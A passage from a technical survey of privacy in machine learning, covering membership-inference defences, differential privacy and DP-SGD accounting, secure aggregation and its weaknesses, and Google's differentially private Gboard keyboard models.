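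The defences were compared with DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise. DP-SGD was tuned for accuracy, with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless (ε was above 3,000 in the first version below and above 100 million in the second). The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

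| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary photographs, LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Distillation with synthetic pictures | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

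On ordinary photographs, distillation with synthetic pictures seemed safer than any other defence that didn't use DP-SGD, but on canaries it was among the worst. DP-SGD exposed less than a tenth as many canaries as HAMP at about the same accuracy. At its highest accuracy, however, DP-SGD leaked more than SELENA and was still less accurate.

Kaya and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, they found that several regularisation methods protected against attacks better than differentially private training, with a similar loss of accuracy. But Kaya and colleagues measured average attack success, using attacks with no separate baseline for each record, so Aerni and colleagues' test is more informative about the people at greatest risk.

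It has limits too, since all the results come from CIFAR-10. DP-SGD used augmentation, but HAMP and RelaxLoss followed their original designs and did not, so adding it to them might narrow the difference. The SELENA canaries are also somewhat artificial, although CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with different labels.

Later work supports the caution that a failed attack can make a model look safer than it is. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that randomness and disparities between attacks undermine conventional evaluations, and built stronger attacks by combining several. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proved that, in some simple settings, a successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the model trained on. Existing attacks may not fully use the knowledge a well-informed attacker has, so such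 an attacker might succeed where they fail.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* is more favourable to regularisation, but it averages leakage rates over whole datasets, so it doesn't address Aerni and colleagues' objection about the most exposed records.

### A joint defence for federated clients

In *United We Defend*, published in January 2026, Bai and colleagues propose CoFedMID, a defence for groups of clients that trust one another, such as institutions under a common administration. One member coordinates the group without seeing the others' data or models. The defence has three parts:

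1. In each round, the coordinator assigns every member a set of classes, with as little overlap as possible, so that the group covers all classes. Members train only on their records from those classes. On CIFAR-100, each member's share falls from 50 classes to 20 during training.
2. From round 10, each member adds back some of the records it left out. It sorts its records into groups by loss and learns which group most improves the model on validation data. An extra term in the loss discourages high confidence on the returned records.
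3. Members add noise to the last layers of their local models, chosen to cancel out when the server averages them. Two clients with equal weights might add +0.08 and −0.08.

The main tests used ten clients with evenly distributed CIFAR-100 photographs and seven attacks that combine evidence from many rounds, including two versions of FedMIA. Either two or five clients used the defence. The table gives the mean AUC of the seven attacks and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 46% without a defence. (The means come from the individual results, because some of the paper's printed averages are too low.)

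| Defence | AUC, two clients | Accuracy change | AUC, five clients | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | – | 0.77 | – |
| CoFedMID | 0.54 | −1 | 0.53 | −3 |
| DP-SGD | 0.57 | −1 | 0.60 | −5 |
| Mixup | 0.58 | −1 | 0.60 | −6 |
| HAMP | 0.60 | −3 | 0.62 | −10 |
| RelaxLoss | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 |

With two defended clients, CoFedMID reduced the average share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 7.0% to 1.6%. Mixup lowered the AUC of one version of the FedMIA attack from 0.82 to 0.65, but the share of members the attack found at the low false positive rate rose from 12.4% to 16.7%.

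When two clients used a defence, DP-SGD came close to CoFedMID. Six of the seven attacks had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 against DP-SGD, but the seventh, SeqMIA, reached 0.81. When all ten clients used a defence, CoFedMID lowered accuracy by four points, and SeqMIA's AUC against it was 0.69. DP-SGD, mixup and HAMP lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points, and SeqMIA's AUC was at least 0.98 against each.

The first part of CoFedMID provided most of its protection. With five defended clients, that part alone cut the AUC of one version of FedMIA from 0.82 to 0.51. The full defence used most records in training only about half as often as usual. Local training took about 1.4 times as long on average. Strongly skewed labels weakened the protection, but FedMIA's AUC still fell from 0.96 to 0.66.

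Bai and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which clients belong to the group and attacks the average of their models, where the noise cancels out. With five defended clients, SeqMIA's AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.59 against one client's model. Bai and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to remove the noise from one client's model. As the paper describes it, each client adds one number to all of its selected parameters, so a server could probably estimate that number from the average shift and subtract it.

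Aerni and colleagues' criticism also applies here, because the tests measured leakage over ordinary photographs. The second part of CoFedMID tends to bring back high-loss records, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge are often outliers and more vulnerable to attack. The penalty on high confidence is meant to protect these records, but a test on canaries is needed to show how well it protects the most exposed ones.

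## Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a record, even with methods not yet invented. A developer achieves it by adding enough randomness to training that the result would have been nearly as likely without the record.

More precisely, take two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. (Some versions replace the record instead of removing it.) A training procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results,

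probability of a result in the set with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 2,981 when ε is 8. The term δ allows a small probability of failure. Developers typically keep it below 1/n for n records, as Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) note in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. A larger δ would permit obvious leaks. With δ = 1/n, a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0.

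The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every record except the one they are targeting. Later processing of the model cannot weaken it unless that processing uses the training data again.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

DP-SGD, the standard method for training a network privately, changes each training step as follows:

1. The developer computes each record's gradient separately and shortens it if it is longer than a fixed limit, C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
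2. The developer adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.
3. The model takes its step using the noisy sum.
4. The developer records the privacy cost of the step and stops before the total exceeds a chosen budget.

When each record's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most C, removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and added noise can hide a change of that size. Records that the model fits badly usually have the largest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence most.

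One way to keep the accounts is to use a quantity called ρ, from a variant named zero-concentrated differential privacy. Each noisy sum that includes a record costs 1 ÷ (2z²), and the costs add up. A simple conversion is

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1 ÷ δ))

With z = 7 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a record that contributes to one sum has ρ = 0.010 and ε = 0.98. If it contributes to four sums, ρ quadruples to 0.041 and ε roughly doubles to 1.98.

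The privacy loss is lower if the developer draws each batch at random, because an attacker can't be sure which steps used a record. Random sampling is difficult with phones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that a phone can take part only when it is charging and on an unmetered network, so the server has limited control over the sample.

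### Protecting a record or a client

The same steps can protect whole clients. The server clips each client's update instead of each record's gradient, then adds noise to the sum of the updates. The guarantee then bounds the difference between training with and without all of a client's data.

Record-level protection is weaker for anyone with several records. If ε is 1 for each record, a patient with five records has an ε of 5, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 148. This is why some patients in Knolle and colleagues' audit were more exposed than the record-level limit seemed to allow. Patient-level protection treats all of a person's records as one contribution and clips that contribution as a whole. If the patient has records at two hospitals that protect their data separately, the two ε values still add up.

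Client-level protection comes close to protecting a person when the clients are phones, although someone with two devices counts as two clients. It is usually impractical for hospitals because there are too few of them to average out the noise. With a noise multiplier of 7, the noise in each parameter is about 0.001 times the clipping limit when averaged over 6,500 phones, but 1.4 times the limit when averaged over five hospitals, which is larger than any hospital's entire update.

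A hospital can instead run DP-SGD on its own patients' records before sending anything. The noise then has to hide only one patient among thousands, and it protects that patient from both the server and other clients. It does not hide facts about the hospital's patients as a group.

### The limit on membership inference

Consider all the models for which an attack would label Maria's record a member. The probability of getting one of these models is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) if her record was in the training data, and its false positive rate (FPR) if it was not. The definition therefore gives

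TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the models for which the attack answers "non-member" gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a limit on the advantage, which is TPR − FPR:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues derived this limit, which is tighter than two earlier ones. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, and *That which we call private* (2019) lowered the limit to 1 − e^(−ε) when δ is 0. The table compares the three limits for δ = 0. Its last two columns give the highest possible accuracy on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, and the highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

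| ε | Yeom and colleagues | 2019 limit | Humphries and colleagues | Highest accuracy | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 147 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the earliest limit on advantage is 1.72, which has no effect because advantage can never exceed 1. The tightest limit, 0.46, still allows an attack to be right 73% of the time on a balanced test. The limit at low false positive rates is more reassuring, because an attack that wrongly flags one in 1,000 non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7 in 1,000 members.

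*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that, when δ is 0, the model can multiply an attacker's estimate of the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a 0.1% estimate of the chance that Maria is a member, the model can raise it to at most 0.27% at ε = 1 and 75% at ε = 8.

These limits assume that Maria's membership reveals nothing about the other records. Suppose the attacker knows that all the members came from the same hospital, but not which of two it was. The attacker may be able to infer the hospital from patterns shared by thousands of patients, and can then classify Maria by where she was treated. Differential privacy does not prevent this because it hides the effect of only one record. When Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to separate members from non-members, attacks could identify members perfectly even after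 private training. They stress that this does not mean differential privacy is broken, since its guarantee never covered this kind of inference.

### Why attacks fail at ε = 8

A differential privacy guarantee at ε = 8 would permit an almost perfect attack, but real attacks perform far worse. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) tested four membership attacks, including one by Carlini and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 models trained by three private methods with ε between 0.1 and 8. The AUC was close to 0.5 in every case, though an aggregate figure can hide a few highly exposed records.

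*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations. First, the differential privacy guarantee covers an attacker who knows every record except one. A real attacker is uncertain about most of the records, and that uncertainty also helps hide the target record. Second, the guarantee covers the worst possible dataset, and real data may be easier to protect.

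To measure the difference, they consider an attacker who knows only that the training data are a random half of a larger group. For one simple private procedure and certain groups, the effective ε against this attacker was as little as 1/75 of the formal value. In that case, a formal ε of 7.5 gives an effective ε of 0.1, which limits the attack's accuracy to 52.5%.

The calculation is for choosing the best option from a list using simulated data, not for training a neural network. The protection also weakened as the data became more spread out, because outliers are easier to detect. A large ε may therefore protect typical patients adequately but leave unusual ones exposed.

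An attack can also give a lower bound on ε. If it has a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then by the first inequality ε must be at least ln(50), or 3.9, when δ is negligible. In Aerni and colleagues' experiments, an adapted attack on the medium-accuracy version of DP-SGD found 2.7% of canaries at the same false positive rate, which implies an ε of at least about 3.3. The formal upper bound was above 3,000. The true ε lies between the two bounds, and better attacks can only raise the lower one.

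Such attacks are still improving. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces one for auditors who have a single trained model and lack the resources to train reference models. It compares the model's confidence on a photograph with its confidence on similar photographs that were not in the training data, which the auditor finds or generates. On three datasets, it substantially outperformed the previous method for auditing a single model. A privately trained model that passes today's tests could do worse on later ones, but no attack can exceed the limit set by the formal ε.

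### What the guarantee covers in attribute inference

Differential privacy also limits how much a person's own record can help an attacker infer a sensitive value. Suppose an attack on Maria's genetic marker would be right 80% of the time if her record were left out of training. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, including her record can divide the 20% error rate by at most 2.7, so the attack can be right at most 92.6% of the time.

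The differential privacy guarantee does not reduce the original 80%, which comes from patterns in other people's records. Jayaraman and Evans' neuron attack relied largely on such patterns, so differentially private training did not stop it.

An attacker can turn any attribute attack into a membership attack with the same advantage, so attribute advantage can't exceed 0.46 at ε = 1 either.

An attacker might try to infer which of two values Maria's record contains, rather than whether her record was present. According to Lowy and colleagues, protection against membership inference also protects any yes-or-no fact in a person's data, although ε may be up to twice as large because changing a value amounts to removing one record and adding another.

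### The cost in accuracy

Noise reduces performance most when the training set is small or the task depends on fine detail. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, trained models centrally on three datasets. RadImageNet is a large collection of radiology scans, and HAM10000 is a much smaller set of skin photographs. The third dataset contains scans in which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours. The first two columns of results give the correlation between predicted and true classes, and the last two give the overlap between predicted and true outlines. A perfect score is 100 in all four columns.

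| ε | RadImageNet | HAM10000 | Liver | Liver tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| 32 (RadImageNet) or 20 | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| 10¹² (RadImageNet) or 10⁹ | 70.8 | 52.0 | 91.2 | 29.7 |
| No protection | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |

At ε = 1, the model trained on RadImageNet kept 90% of the score it reached without differential privacy, while the one trained on HAM10000 was barely better than chance. The tumour model was useless at every setting that gave a meaningful privacy guarantee.

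Ziller and colleagues report that differential privacy, even with huge values of ε, stopped a strong but realistic attempt to reconstruct training images. They conclude that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent, but acknowledge that protecting against membership inference still requires smaller values. A hospital that chose ε = 10⁹ would be relying entirely on known attacks failing.

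### Masks that cancel

If the server clips the updates and adds the noise, clients have to trust it with their unprotected updates. Secure aggregation reduces the trust required by letting the server compute the sum without seeing individual updates.

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, want to add their numbers, 5, 8 and 4. They work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 37 for A and B, 62 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. In each pair, one client adds the secret number to its own number and the other subtracts it from its own.

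| Client | Number | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 37 + 62 | 104, sent as 4 |
| B | 8 | − 37 + 81 | 52 |
| C | 4 | − 62 − 81 | −139, sent as 61 |

The server adds 4, 52 and 61 to get 117, which is 17 modulo 100, the true total. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Without knowing the masks, the server can learn nothing else, because each client was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99.

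Real updates contain millions of fractions, so clients first scale and round them to whole numbers, and they use a modulus large enough that the true sum never wraps around. If C disconnects after agreeing on its masks, those of A and B no longer cancel. In practical protocols, clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets, so that if enough clients remain, they can work out the missing masks.

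The protocol can't protect a client if the server and all the other clients work together. If A and C tell the server their masks, the server can recover B's number. Hiding updates also prevents the server from using defences that compare them, such as Angular Trimmed-mean.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, can serve the same purpose. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a doctoral dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel that combined it with federated learning on about 21,800 heart recordings. Encryption increased computation by about 30% when simulated hospitals held the same measurements for different patients, and by up to 1,200% when the data were divided in more complicated ways. Because encryption adds no noise to the result, it barely changed accuracy, but it also does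 not limit what an attacker can infer from the result.

### What the sum still reveals

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) asked how well the other clients' updates hide one client's update. They treated the sum of those other updates as if it were the noise in a differentially private procedure.

In their test, the server knows that a client sent one of two possible updates and has to decide which. It simulates training 25,000 times to learn how ordinary updates vary, subtracts each candidate from the sum of the clients' updates, and checks which remainder looks more like a sum of ordinary updates. The researchers trained small networks on census records and handwritten digits, with 60, 70 or 90 clients per round.

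On the census data, the server's false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5% after one round. The server did even better on the digits, where the model had 7,850 parameters instead of 210. Using 90 clients instead of 60 helped only slightly.

The number of parameters matters because each one gives the server another clue. Under simplifying assumptions about the size of updates, the two candidates can be separated by at least

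2 × √(d ÷ n)

standard deviations of the noise, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of other clients. This is the same pattern as in the cosine test for records. To reduce the lower limit to one standard deviation, where the server would still be right about 69% of the time, the federation would need four other clients per parameter. A model with a million parameters would need four million clients in every round.

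The result is narrower than the title suggests. The server chose between two complete updates, which the researchers had selected to be as different as possible. An attacker looking for Maria's record would have to distinguish a hospital's update with her record from one without it, and the two could be nearly identical. The experiment shows that secure aggregation gives no strong guarantee by itself, but not how often a server could find one patient.

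A server can estimate one client's update by comparing sums from different rounds. If clients A, B and C take part in one round and only B and C in the next, subtracting the second sum from the first gives a rough estimate of A's update. It is rough because updates change between rounds, but a server with hundreds of sums can combine many such comparisons. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that membership inference was more accurate when the server separated out only the features its attack needed than when it tried to recover whole updates.

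Keeping the same clients in every round prevents this kind of subtraction. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) concluded that a participant in a federation of pharmaceutical companies could still discover that someone had trained on a particular compound, but not which company, as long as all the companies took part in every round.

The masks don't prevent a dishonest server from choosing which model each client trains. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that, however many clients take part, a server can get round the protocol by sending them different models. If it sends everyone except the target a model that produces an update of zero, the sum is the target's update.

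Secure aggregation computes the same sum as ordinary averaging, apart from rounding, so it produces essentially the same model. LiRA and other attacks on confidence scores work just as well against it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes that in medical research, hiding the messages doesn't limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

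### Who adds the noise

Secure aggregation hides individual updates and differential privacy limits what the result reveals, so developers often combine them. There are three main ways to add the noise that differential privacy requires. Suppose n clients take part and the sum of their updates needs noise with standard deviation σ.

| Method | Noise added by each client | Noise in the sum | Whom it protects against |
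|---|---|---|---|
| Central: the server adds the noise | None | σ | Other clients and outside users |
| Local: each client protects itself | σ | σ × √n | The server too |
| Distributed: clients add shares under secure aggregation | σ ÷ √n | σ | The server too, if it follows the protocol |

Local noise requires the least trust but reduces accuracy the most. With 10,000 clients, the sum contains 100 times as much noise as under the central method. Distributed noise avoids this because independent noise partly cancels. Each client's share of the noise would be far too small to protect its update alone, but the server sees only the sum.

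The distributed method still depends on other clients. If a fifth of them drop out or tell the server what noise they added, the remaining noise falls to 89% of the intended level. A developer can compensate by asking each client to add slightly more noise.

Recent studies agree that local noise can reduce accuracy more than central noise. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) states that secure aggregation with differential privacy offers the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy as the central method, and warns that local noise may give poor accuracy at acceptable levels of risk. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) found that both central and local noise reduced accuracy modestly on moderately difficult tasks, but that local noise reduced it sharply on CIFAR-100.

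The 2025 study also found that accuracy under local noise could fall as more clients took part, and attributed this to accumulating noise. That explanation is incomplete, because with n clients the total noise grows with √n but the total signal grows with n, so the noise in an average should shrink.

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses several servers instead of pairwise masks. Each client adds noise to its gradient, splits the result into random pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each server. No single server can learn anything from its piece. Wei et al. report substantially higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting the gradients doesn't change their sum, so any improvement must come from adding less noise per client. The privacy of each client's update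 then depends on the servers not colluding.

### Google's keyboard models

Google uses federated learning to train the small language models that suggest words in its keyboard app, Gboard. Each model has 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The developers first train it on public web text, which saves about 1,000 rounds of private training. At least 6,500 phones then take part in each round as clients. Each phone clips its update, and the server adds noise with a multiplier of 7. For the British English model, the clipping limit was 5, so the noise had a standard deviation of 35 in the sum of the updates and 0.005 in their average.

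The training algorithm, DP-FTRL, adds noise to running totals of the updates instead of to each round separately. The German model trained for 930 rounds. With independent noise in every round, the final total would have contained 930 separate amounts of noise, together about 30 times as large as one. DP-FTRL builds the total from no more than ten partial sums, so its noise is at most about three times as large as one. But each update enters several partial sums, which weakens the privacy guarantee. The German model had a ρ of 0.48, although no phone contributed more than four times.

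*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 Gboard models had differential privacy guarantees with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The first model, for Spanish in Spain, had an ε of 8.9 in 2022. Making phones wait longer between contributions helped reduce it to 5.37, and a better way of correlating the noise reduced it to 3.42.

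The Brazilian Portuguese model reached ε = 0.994. Its training used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds. An attacker's advantage against this model can't exceed 0.46. At ε = 8.9 the limit is 0.9997, so that guarantee rules out almost nothing in the worst case, although Google describes values of ε around 10 as reasonable for machine learning.

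*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model trained on users' data had a differential privacy guarantee. Google had also adopted a newer algorithm, BLT-DP-FTRL. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) found that it balances privacy and usefulness better than the original DP-FTRL and, unlike the version used for Brazilian Portuguese, can run for any number of rounds.

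Differential privacy seems to have made the suggestions little worse for users. In live tests against earlier neural models without differential privacy, Xu and colleagues found that the share of suggestions that users picked fell by 0.39% for US English and rose by 0.18% for Brazilian Portuguese and 0.19% for Indian English. The earlier models may not have had the same public pre-training, so the comparison could understate the harm done by the noise.

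The guarantee applies to a device rather than a person, and it leaves out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning. It also depends on trusting the server, because the server adds the noise. The developers used secure aggregation for two models, US English and Spanish in Spain, but found it notably slower. Even with secure aggregation, the server had access to each round's sum before adding noise.

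Few federations have enough clients to match these results. If a federation has a million phones and uses 6,500 per round, each phone has to contribute about once every 153 rounds, or roughly 20 times in 3,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues consider strong privacy guarantees difficult to achieve with a federation of that size.
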